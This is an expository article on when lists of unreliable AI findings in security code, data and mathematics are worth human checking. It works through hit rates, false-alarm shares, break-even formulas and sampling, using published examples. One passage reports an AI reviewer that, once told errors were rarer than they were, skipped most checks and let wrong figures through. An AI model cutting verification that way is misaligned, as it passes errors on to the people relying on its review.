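# When unreliable AI findings are worth checking: hit rates, false alarms and the cost of human verification

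## What an unreliable finding is and how its hit rate arises

An AI system that searches program code, experimental data or documents can return a long list of findings within hours. A finding is a specific claim that a person could check, such as that there is a bug or a risk, or that a hypothesis is true. Producing the list costs almost nothing, but an expert has to spend time establishing which findings are real. On many lists most are wrong, so the list may not be worth having.

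Most of the measured cases come from software security. Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, ran an AI scan on one of its own applications, which has 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees, and returned 3,560 findings. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes the company's estimate that checking the findings, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, would cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. That is 1,780 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. The half hour is the vendor's assumption and may well be too low for difficult cases. Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, estimates that each security report curl receives takes hours to days.

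A list of unreliable findings can be worth considering because people can check a claim without believing its source. Suppose an AI reports that a certain file crashes a certain program. Anyone can test this by opening the file in the program, and the AI's track record has no bearing on the result. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that nobody can assume the AI writing code at OpenAI is trustworthy or correct, so somebody or something must check its work. They also observe that writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while refuting a proposed one usually needs only a few targeted checks. Where that difference holds, people can leave the search to an unreliable machine and do the easier work of checking what it finds.

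Checking a finding takes effort even when the report is detailed and includes a test. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a report of nearly 4,000 words, with its own test program, sent to QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computer hardware. After some time with it, a developer could work out that if someone corrupts the data stream that moves a running virtual machine from one host to another, the receiving side aborts. Bennée still found it hard to tell whether this was a critical issue, and expected that a specialist would have to look. A list of findings is worth checking only if its hit rate, the share of its findings that prove true, is above a break-even level set by the value of a true finding and the effort of a check.

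Whether a finding "proves true" depends on what exactly it claims. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) gives the example of a program that already requires administrator rights to run. A report may accurately describe how this program can do what administrators do, but that ability is not a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings in open-source software that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed 1,587 of them as real (90.6%), but only 1,094 as both real and that severe (62.4%). The hit rate was therefore 28 percentage points higher for "there is a bug here" than for "there is a serious bug here".

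### The two-by-two table

Every item an AI examines either has the problem or is harmless, and the AI either flags it or does not flag it. The table below gives invented numbers for the four resulting groups. The AI has examined 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of a program), of which 100 contain a bug.

| | Has a bug | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
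| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the rates that matter here are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all examined items that have the problem | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity (also recall, true-positive rate) | Share of real problems that the AI flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the AI wrongly flags | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
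| Hit rate (also precision, positive predictive value) | Share of reported findings that prove true | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| False-alarm share (also false discovery rate) | Share of reported findings that prove wrong | 495 / 585 = 85% |

The false-positive rate and the false-alarm share count the same 495 mistakes. The false-positive rate divides them by all the items that should not have been flagged, which gives 5%, while the false-alarm share divides them by all the items that were flagged, which gives 85%. The person checking the list cares about the 85%, because it is the share of findings on the list that are wrong.

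Press and company reports very often write "false-positive rate" when they mean the false-alarm share. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the security company Semgrep ran two AI coding agents on 11 open-source web applications, and its staff checked all 445 findings by hand. The headline result for Claude Code was a 14% "true positive rate" and an 86% "false positive rate". These percentages come from 46 real vulnerabilities among 330 findings, so the 14% is a hit rate and the 86% a false-alarm share. Calculating the actual false-positive rate would require counting all the harmless places in the code, and code has no natural unit for that count. If each line counts as one item, 284 false alarms in more than 800,000 lines give a false-positive rate below 0.04%. Sensitivity cannot be calculated either, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities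 the applications contain, and Semgrep acknowledges that it could not accurately measure the misses.

Anthropic (2026) also gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% on the public dashboard of its bug-disclosure programme. In statistics that phrase means sensitivity, but the dashboard's definition, given next to the number, is that of a hit rate. Of the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed by November 2, 2026, 6,009 were confirmed as valid. The rate covers only these reviewed findings, out of 37,966 candidates. *Project Glasswing* reports that the internet company Cloudflare considers the model's "false positive rate" better than that of human testers, but this is less useful because it comes with no figure or denominator.

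Researchers are generally more careful. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), a comparison of bug detectors on real projects, correctly uses the term "high false discovery rates". But even specialists have trouble with the names. Colquhoun's *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014) used "false discovery rate" for the probability that a statistically significant result is a product of chance. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) thought that "false-positive rate" might have been the better choice, because "false discovery rate" already had a use in work on multiple comparisons. The only safe way to tell what such a rate measures is to check its denominator.

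A count of raw findings doesn't give a hit rate either. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Some of the other findings may have been correct but dropped because they repeated another finding or were trivial.

A good hit rate also doesn't imply good sensitivity. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives*, a later benchmark, compares two ways of using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. With a guided prompt, 71.4% of the reported findings were real, but they made up only 12.6% of the real vulnerabilities in the test. Inside Semgrep's own product, the hit rate was about the same, at 69.4%, but the sensitivity was 43.5%. Someone who checked every finding from the guided prompt would have found most of them real, but could not have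 told from the list alone that about seven in eight of the real vulnerabilities were missing.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the detector. The hit rate depends on the detector and also on how common the problem is in the material it searches. Bayes' rule states the connection, most simply in terms of odds. (A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, one case with the problem for every nine without.) In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

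posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the finding is true than if it is false. When the only evidence is that the AI flagged the item, the ratio equals sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 for the detector in the table. The posterior odds are the odds that a flagged item is real, and the hit rate equals those odds divided by one plus those odds.

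Here is that same detector at three base rates, with counts per 10,000 items:

| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | True findings | False alarms | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18 to 9 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 18 to 999 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all items are harmless in every row, while the number of true findings falls by a factor of ten each time. A detector that looks excellent on a test set where one item in ten has a bug can therefore be close to useless on code where one in a thousand does. Fixing the bugs an AI finds also lowers a project's base rate, so a detector with the same two error rates will have a lower hit rate there next time.

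Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through an extreme case in which software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The example assumes an installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. The prior odds that any one record is intrusive are then about 1 to 50,000. Even if the software catches every intrusive record, its false-positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% at that false-positive rate reduces the hit rate only to 58%, whereas raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 with perfect sensitivity reduces it to about 2%.

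When problems are rare, almost all the room to improve a detector's hit rate lies in flagging fewer harmless things. The hit rate rises with the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 90% of problems can raise the ratio by at most a ninth by catching the rest. Each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate multiplies the ratio by ten if sensitivity stays the same.

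The same rule applies to scientific hypotheses. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) argues that the probability that a claimed result is true depends on the probability of the hypothesis before the study, the study's statistical power and its significance level. These are the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate under other names. If one in a hundred of the hypotheses tested in a field is true, and its studies have 90% power and use the usual 5% significance level, the middle row of the table applies even if no researcher makes a mistake.

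The hit rates of real AI systems vary from one codebase to another. In Semgrep's first experiment, all ten of Claude Code's findings of one type of access-control flaw were real in one application, and none of seven were real in another. Mythos Preview had hit rates above 90% across open-source software but did much worse on curl. CyberScoop reports that a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and that human researchers found four of them to be false or to have no effect on security. A low base rate would explain this, because people and other AI tools had already searched curl for years, which would have left fewer bugs to find. But five findings are very few, and the two hit rates were measured by different standards. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if it falls outside what the software is meant to defend against, whereas the curl reviewers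 rejected bugs that had no security impact.

The three-row table holds sensitivity and the false-positive rate fixed, but in practice both may shift with the material. In the same Semgrep experiment, Claude Code's hit rate was 22% for the access-control flaw and 5% for SQL injection, where an attacker smuggles database commands into a program's input. Semgrep attributed the 5% to the model's difficulty in following data through several files. That is a weakness of the detector, but a low hit rate can also arise because a flaw is rare, and the hit rate alone can't show which is the cause.

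### Scores and cut-offs

The detector's two error rates are partly a matter of choice. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists worked out by the mid-1950s, describes this choice. Suppose the AI scores every item for how suspicious it looks and reports everything above a cut-off. Items with a real problem score higher on average than items without one, but the scores overlap, since some harmless code looks dangerous and some bugs look harmless. Because of this overlap, no cut-off avoids both false alarms and misses. A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms but more misses, and a lower one does the reverse.

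Raising the cut-off can increase the hit rate considerably. At a base rate of 1%, the detector from the first table reports 90 of 100 real bugs and 495 false alarms at its original cut-off, a hit rate of 15%. If the scores of bugs and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width, raising the cut-off until only 1% of harmless items pass it leaves about 73 real bugs and 99 false alarms, a hit rate of 42%. At 0.1%, about 43 real bugs and 10 false alarms remain and the hit rate is 81%, but the detector now misses 57 of the 100 bugs instead of 10. A list of mostly wrong findings may thus come from a capable detector with a low cut-off. Whether that cut-off is sensible depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

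Language models seldom attach a numerical score to their findings, so the wording of their instructions largely sets the cut-off for what they report. Trębacz and colleagues moved OpenAI's code reviewer along the trade-off with guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to "share as many findings as possible". When they gave a model access to the whole code base and let it run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. In the theory's terms, the extra information moved the two groups of scores further apart, which changing the cut-off cannot do.

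Semgrep told the model in its prompt that people had already reported several vulnerabilities of the given type in the code, and asked it to find all of them. This wording strongly encourages a low cut-off, which may explain some of the 86%.

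## Calculating the break-even hit rate

The break-even hit rate follows from a simple model with five quantities:

- h is the hit rate.
- V is the value of a true finding, in money.
- t1 is the number of hours an expert needs to confirm a true finding.
- t0 is the number of hours the expert needs to reject a false one.
- w is the value of an hour of the expert's time in its next-best use.

A finding proves true with probability h, so checking one gains hV on average. The check takes t1 hours with probability h and t0 hours with probability 1 − h, and each hour costs w. Hence:

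net value per finding = hV − w(h t1 + (1 − h) t0)

At break-even the net value is zero. Moving the terms that contain h to one side gives h(V + w t0 − w t1) = w t0, and so:

break-even hit rate = w t0 / (V + w t0 − w t1)

If true and false findings take the same time t to check, this reduces to wt / V, the cost of one check divided by the value of one true finding. If a bug is worth $5,000, an expert's time is worth $100 an hour and each check takes an hour, the break-even hit rate is 2%, because fifty checks cost $5,000 and turn up one bug worth that much. A list on which 95% of the findings are wrong is then well worth checking. The formula only makes sense if V is larger than w t1. Otherwise even a true finding costs more to confirm than it is worth, and no hit rate is high enough.

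The break-even hit rate depends much more on t0 than on t1. With the same $5,000 bug and checking time at $100 an hour, raising t1 from one hour to ten moves the break-even from 2% to 2.4%, while cutting t0 from one hour to six minutes lowers it from 2% to 0.2%. Most findings on a poor list are false, so t0, the time it takes to reject them, determines whether the list is usable. Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take more time to assess, and describes many AI reports as professional-looking but often wrong about security. If better writing lengthens t0 without raising the hit rate, the list becomes less worth checking.

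V is the hardest of the five to estimate. It should be net of the cost of the fix, it is zero for a finding that repeats something known, and it depends on whether anyone will act. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the applications Contrast Security monitors have an average of 106 open findings each, and that teams fix 3.4 a month per application. At that pace, a finding added to the end of the queue waits about two and a half years. Unless it is serious enough to be fixed sooner, its V may be close to zero even if it is true.

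If generating each finding also costs g, the break-even hit rate becomes (w t0 + g) / (V + w t0 − w t1). This formula applies when deciding whether to run a scan. Once the list exists, that money is already spent, so the original formula applies when deciding whether to check it. A team might therefore sensibly decline to buy a scan but still check the same list if they got it for free.

For a cheap scan g is negligible, but not for agents that work for days. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search 12 components of Windows without access to the source code. The models produced 334 reports for $26,023 in fees, or $78 a report. Of these, 248 described a real bug that the same model had not already reported. Such a bug was worth about $2,700 on average, based on the top awards in Microsoft's bounty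 programme. If an expert had spent an hour at $100 on each report, the fees would have raised the break-even hit rate from 3.8% to 6.7%. The actual rate was 74%, so the reports were well worth producing and checking.

### What an expert's hour is worth

Often, w should be the value of what the expert would otherwise do with the hour, rather than the expert's wage. Suppose the expert would otherwise hunt for bugs unaided and find one every 20 hours. An hour is then worth V / 20, so with one-hour checks the break-even hit rate is (V / 20) / V, or 5%, whatever a bug is worth.

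The same comparison can be made in findings per hour:

true findings per hour = h / (h t1 + (1 − h) t0)

If 5% of the AI's findings are true and each takes an hour to check, the expert confirms one true finding every 20 hours on average, the same rate as when working alone. This calculation is convenient because experts can usually estimate how long they take to find a bug, but few can put a price on one. It assumes that both methods find equally valuable bugs. If the AI's true findings are worth half as much, the break-even hit rate doubles to 10%. Stenberg observes that new findings do tend to be less serious.

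A list with a 3% hit rate falls between the two break-even rates. Checking it is better than spending the hour on other work worth $100, but worse than hunting unaided. The right w is the value of the best alternative the expert would actually take up.

Findings per hour can never exceed 1 / t1, even if every finding is true. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this kind of limit, in which the human capacity to verify, rather than intelligence, now limits growth.

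### Eight reports of one bug

An experiment from May 2025, old by the standards of this field, shows how much depends on what one counts. The security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes testing OpenAI's model o3 on ksmbd, a component of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a flaw there by hand and wanted to see whether o3 would find it too. The model received about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw, and Heelan ran the same request 100 times. Eight runs found the flaw, 66 found nothing, and 28 reports were false. (The published counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

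Eight of the 36 reports are true, but all eight describe the same flaw. The hit rate is 22% if every true report counts, far above either break-even, but only 1 in 36, or 2.8%, if repeats are excluded. An expert who spent an hour on each report would take 36 hours to learn of one bug, while the expert in the earlier example needs only 20 hours to find one unaided. Counting an hour for each repeat is a little harsh, since a checker soon recognises them. But even if the seven repeats took no time, the other 29 reports would take 29 hours, which is still longer than searching unaided.

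The repeats do help the checker find the flaw early. If the 36 reports arrive in random order, the checker reaches a true one after about four on average. Those four hours are very productive and the remaining ones turn up nothing new, but the checker can't know that the remaining reports don't contain a second bug. The comparison with unaided work should therefore use the number of distinct findings per hour, and strictly speaking the number expected per hour from the checking still to be done.

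Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. Only one run in 100 found the known flaw, but another report described a flaw that was new to Heelan, in which one connection logs a user off and frees memory that a second connection is still using. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50 but did not say exactly what it counts. If it means one true report for every 50 false ones, the hit rate is about 2%. If each check takes an hour, that rate is right at break-even for a $5,000 bug and well short of 5%.

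Both inputs are debatable. A Linux kernel flaw that an attacker can reach over a network may be worth much more than $5,000, and at $50,000 the break-even hit rate is 0.2%. An hour per report may also be too high an estimate. Heelan estimated that the code behind the original flaw would take ten minutes to explain to a colleague, so someone who knows ksmbd well might reject many false reports about as quickly. At ten minutes each, 51 reports take eight and a half hours to check, which is much better than one bug every 20 hours.

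Heelan concluded that o3 was worth an expert's time. Some of its reports on the original flaw showed that Heelan's own fix was incomplete, but Heelan wasn't sure of having the patience to notice this among so many false reports. The formula holds only if the checker recognises every true finding. If a tired checker recognises only 70% of them, the expected gain falls to 0.7hV, and a break-even hit rate of 2% rises to 2.9%.

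An average hit rate can also mislead someone deciding whether to keep running a model. In the Windows experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each model the same budget and recorded when it made each discovery. In the first third of its budget, xAI's Grok 4.7 submitted 18 reports, all of them distinct bugs. In the second third, 6 of its 12 reports were distinct bugs, and in the last third, only 1 of 12 was. Its overall rate was 60%, but the last third probably lost money. Checking 12 reports at $100 each would cost $1,200, and a third of the fees adds about $1,370, for a total of about $2,570. Grok's bugs were worth $2,300 on average, and it found only one in that third. Returns don't always diminish like this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51 distinct bugs in the first third, 22 in the second and 43 in the last.

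### The $315 scan

The scan with 3,560 findings that Stenberg quotes comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, which priced the half-hour checks at $72 an hour. Contrast sells tools that monitor running applications, and the article ends by recommending that approach, so the company has a commercial interest in making AI scans look expensive.

The arithmetic is correct but covers only costs. The fees add nine cents per finding, bringing the total to about $128,500. At $5,000 per true finding, 26 true findings would cover that total, so about 0.7% of the list must be real to break even. Contrast Security calls the vast majority of the findings noise. That may well be true, but the list could still be worth checking. If 99% of the findings were noise, the other 1% would be worth $178,000.

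The company gives no hit rate for the full list. It describes two findings rated critical, both of which proved harmless. In a separate test, a panel of AI models confirmed 14.9% of 523 findings, and engineers judged half of those that remained to be false. On any reading of these results, at least 7% of the 523 were real. The article doesn't establish that the full list was similar, but if it was, checking would pay for itself if the average true finding were worth only about $500.

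The result depends much more on the half hour assumed for each check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs (2026)*, a study of conventional bug-finding software in industry, reports that manually inspecting one alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes. Stenberg's figure for curl is hours to days, but that covers the full assessment of a report on heavily audited code. The table applies a range of times to the 3,560 findings, again assuming $72 an hour for the engineer except in the last column.

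| Time per check | Cost of checking everything | Break-even at $5,000 per true finding | Break-even if the engineer finds such a bug unaided in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $64,000 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 30 minutes | $128,000 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 4 hours | $1.0 million | 5.8% | 20% |
| 16 hours | $4.1 million | 23% | 80% |

A list with a hit rate of 5% is well worth checking in the top two rows but not in the bottom one. Using the formula therefore requires measuring the checking time as carefully as the hit rate.

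Contrast Security also tried a more thorough scan, with a specialised agent for each type of flaw. It estimated that covering the same application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including checking. If each true finding is worth $5,000, the thorough scan would need 13 to 30 of them to break even, compared with 26 for the cheap scan. Because the total costs are so close, the better scan is the one that returns more distinct true findings, but which one does is unknown because the company did not complete the thorough scan. On a smaller application of 50,000 lines, fees were small compared with the cost of checking. Three scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings for $3, $50 and $236. Even the most expensive cost only $12 per finding, while half an hour of checking costs $36.

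### Trying the AI first and redoing its failures

The same calculation applies when an AI does a whole piece of work and an expert reviews it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared several AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let p be the share of results that are good enough, M the time the model takes, R the time for the review and H the time to do the task by hand. Then:

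expected time = M + R + (1 − p)H

Without the model the expert spends H, so trying it saves time only if p is greater than (M + R) / H. Reviews took 109 minutes on average and the tasks took 404 minutes by hand, while the models took only a few minutes, so the break-even is about 27%. As in the 5% example, this is the time for one check divided by the time the expert would need alone. It is much higher here because a review takes over a quarter as long as doing the task by hand.

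| Model | Share of results good enough | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

These models are out of date, but they fall on both sides of the break-even hit rate. An expert who kept asking GPT-4o until it succeeded would take more than twice as long as one who never used it. With unlimited tries the expected time is (M + R) / p, so repetition increases whatever time a single try saves or loses. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals if review and failures are ignored. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that review time alone would limit its speed advantage to 3.6 times even if every result were good.

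Patwardhan and colleagues counted a result as good enough only if graders preferred it to a professional's work. This strict standard makes the models look slower than they might be in practice. However, their formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that reviewers miss, which makes the models look better.

### Why the best choice can change abruptly

Several models from 2026 treat delegation and checking as a single decision. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker chooses what share of the work to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the output. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. For any given level of checking, the worker's net benefit changes linearly with the share delegated, so it is almost always best to delegate everything or nothing. If a slight improvement in the AI makes the net benefit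 rise with delegation instead of fall, the best choice jumps from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

With the paper's illustrative parameters, a worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand. Suppose that doing a task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 1, and that a full-effort check also reduces it by 1 and catches 29% of the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds at 67% of tasks, the worker does best to do everything by hand. At 68%, it is best to delegate everything and check with about a quarter of full effort, which catches 9% of the errors. From 74% upwards, it is best to delegate everything without checking.

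When the AI improves from 67% to 68%, the share of tasks that end in success falls from 75% to 70%. The worker is about equally well off before and after the switch, because the effort saved makes up for the extra failures. An employer who loses more from each failure may be worse off.

Likewise, if the findings on a list look alike, each one checked changes the total net value by the same amount, so the best policy is to check all of them or none. For whoever bears both the costs and the benefits, a mistake near the threshold loses little. If the break-even hit rate is 5% because the expert could earn $250 an hour unaided, checking a list with a 4% hit rate loses $50 an hour, and one with a 1% hit rate loses $200. When findings differ and the expert can start with the most promising, checking only some of them can be best. Huang and colleagues likewise get partial delegation once they add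 a cost that grows faster than the share delegated.

Lijo studies work that somebody will use whether or not anyone checks it, whereas an unchecked finding usually goes unused. High accuracy therefore makes checking pointless in Lijo's model. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds k / (c − r), where k is the average time needed to find an existing error, c is the time lost later if an error goes undetected, and r is the time needed to repair an error found by checking. If k is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and r is 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. Above the threshold, the best amount of checking rises from zero without a jump, growing with the logarithm of the error rate.

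In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. It was told how often the drafts were wrong and what errors and checks would cost. It checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two close to the break-even point for those costs. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment tested one AI model given explicit costs, and people may well switch more gradually.

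These calculations treat the value of an hour as fixed, which fails when a team is close to capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models tasks that wait in line for human attention. Waiting time in such a queue grows with u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time that the team is busy. That factor is 9 when the team is busy 90% of the time and 19 at 95%. Each extra check delays everything behind it, so w and the break-even hit rate both rise with the load. In the model, reviewers under pressure rationally let more AI output through unchecked. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if it handles enough of the work, and if reviewing its output and fixing missed errors is expected to take less time than doing the work by hand.

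Using AI can reduce the average work per task and still make the average wait longer. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and each takes exactly an hour by hand. By Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, a task then waits 30 minutes on average before work starts. Now suppose an AI cuts the human work to an 18-minute review, but one task in twenty then needs ten hours of repairs. The average work per task falls to 48 minutes, but the average wait rises to about two and a quarter hours. Checks that usually take minutes but occasionally take days would have the same effect, and t1 and t0 don't include the delay because they only average the hours spent on checks.

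## Measuring the hit rate and the hours each check takes

A team can measure the hit rate and the two checking times needed for the break-even calculation on one random sample of findings. The team checks each finding in the sample fully and records the verdict and the hours it took.

The team should use a random number generator to pick which findings to check, because the top of a list often holds the findings that the AI rated most severe, and reviewers who choose for themselves may take the ones that look quick. A finding should stay in the sample even if it is hard to check, because dropping the hard ones would distort both the hit rate and the times. The team should also set the sample size beforehand. If 5% of the findings on a long list are true and a team stops at its first true finding, the hit rate it calculates will average about 16%, because a lucky early success gives a very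 high rate.

Before the first check, the team should write down what counts as true and how it will treat findings that remain unclear. It also needs a rough idea of how often its checkers are wrong. If 5% of the findings on a list are true and checkers confirm one in twenty of the false ones, the measured hit rate will be nearly 10%. Having a second person judge part of the sample without seeing the first verdicts gives a rough indication of this error.

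The time log should cover every check, including those that end in rejection or without a verdict, and count the hours of everyone involved. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that several of the seven members of curl's security team usually work on assessing a report. If four people discuss a finding for an hour, the log should record four hours.

The formula uses the mean time for true findings and the mean time for false ones, because the total time needed to check a long list depends on the mean. The median can be badly misleading. If nine checks take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes eight hours, the median is 10 minutes but the mean is 57. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 reports by hand for *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, an average of at least 25 minutes each. That included working out why the tools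 had gone wrong, which an ordinary check doesn't require.

Findings from different tools need separate samples. The same study labelled 6,442 warnings from eleven tools, using OpenAI's Codex for most of the labelling and people to validate part of it. It classed 5,896 (92%) as false. But the lowest false-alarm share for any tool was 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java, so the pooled figure would be a poor guide for someone who uses only one of the tools.

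### How much a sample can settle

Suppose a team samples 100 of the 3,560 findings from Contrast Security's scan, and 6 prove true. The estimated hit rate is 6%, but another 100 findings would probably give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: the method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Wilson's version works well even when hits are rare:

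interval = (p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of findings checked, p is the share that proved true, and z is 1.96. For 6 true findings in 100 checks, the interval runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. If the logged checks took half an hour on average, both break-even rates calculated earlier for that list (0.7% and 2.5%) lie below the interval, so the rest of the list is worth checking. If they took four hours, the lower break-even rate is 5.8%, which falls inside the interval, so the team needs a larger sample to decide.

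The next table shows how the interval narrows when a tenth of the sampled findings are true.

| Findings checked | True | 95% interval | Hours, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30% | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21% | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17% | 50 |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13% | 200 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. In this example, a team with a break-even rate of 1% could stop after 20 checks, while a team with a break-even rate of 8% would still be unsure after 400 whether the findings are worth checking.

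The formula assumes each check is independent evidence. If ten findings come from one misunderstanding of the same function, checking all ten reveals little more than checking one. In that case, grouping related findings first and then sampling the groups is better.

If the true hit rate is p, the chance of n checks turning up no true findings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 checks with no true findings, the hit rate could still be as high as 6%.

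With a break-even rate of 2%, fifty false alarms in a row don't justify abandoning a list. Ruling out a 2% hit rate takes about 150 in a row, or 75 hours at half an hour each. By the same rule, if all 50 findings in a sample prove true, up to 6% of the rest of the list could still be false.

### Several hit rates for one set of answers

Even a perfect sample gives a different hit rate for each standard of truth. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its model Gemini Deep Think. In December 2025 they ran it on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's built-in verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down to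 27, which specialists then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 gave these results:

| Standard | Answers that met it | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct, and answers the question Erdős intended | 13 | 6.5% |
| Correct, answers the intended question, and seems to be new | 4 | 2.0% |

The remaining 137 answers were fundamentally flawed. Of the technically correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, often a trivial one. This usually happened because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions. Sometimes the database, or Erdős, had stated the problem wrongly. The other 13 answered the intended questions. In five of these, Aletheia pointed to a published solution, and in four it rediscovered one. The last four appeared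 to be new, but two solved only part of a problem, and the specialists thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

Finding out whether anyone had already published a solution, and whether the answer addressed the intended problem, took longer than checking the proofs or any other step. One solution turned up in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently hadn't noticed that they were solving an Erdős problem. At one point nine answers appeared to be new, but that number fell as the search went on. Feng and colleagues call their classification at best an upper bound on novelty, since an earlier solution may still be found. A formal proof that a computer can check would not have shortened this search.

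The agent is a year old, so its hit rates don't show how current systems perform, but anyone measuring a hit rate still has to choose a standard for what counts as a hit. In the break-even formula, the hit rate, the value of a true finding and the checking times must all refer to the same standard. Someone who wants new theorems should use the 2% hit rate and include the literature search in the time for checking a true finding. Combining the 31.5% rate with the value of a new theorem would overstate the expected gain almost sixteenfold.

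The mathematicians graded nearly the whole list, so these rates describe it with almost no sampling error. The share of the 212 that answered the intended question lies between 6.1% and 11.8%, depending on how one counts the twelve ambiguous answers. Graders can also disagree about a clear answer. Four of the five mathematicians who judged Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it as too loose because it relied on "standard comparison theorems" at an important step, and the five still disagreed after discussing it.

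### The disputed figures for Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides much larger numbers, but they are harder to interpret because their denominators differ. In May 2026, 90.6% of the 1,752 assessed findings were real bugs and 62.4% were severe, but these were all findings that the model had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives a similar rate for findings of all severities. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8% of those reviewed. By November 2 the rate had reached 94.2%, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates.

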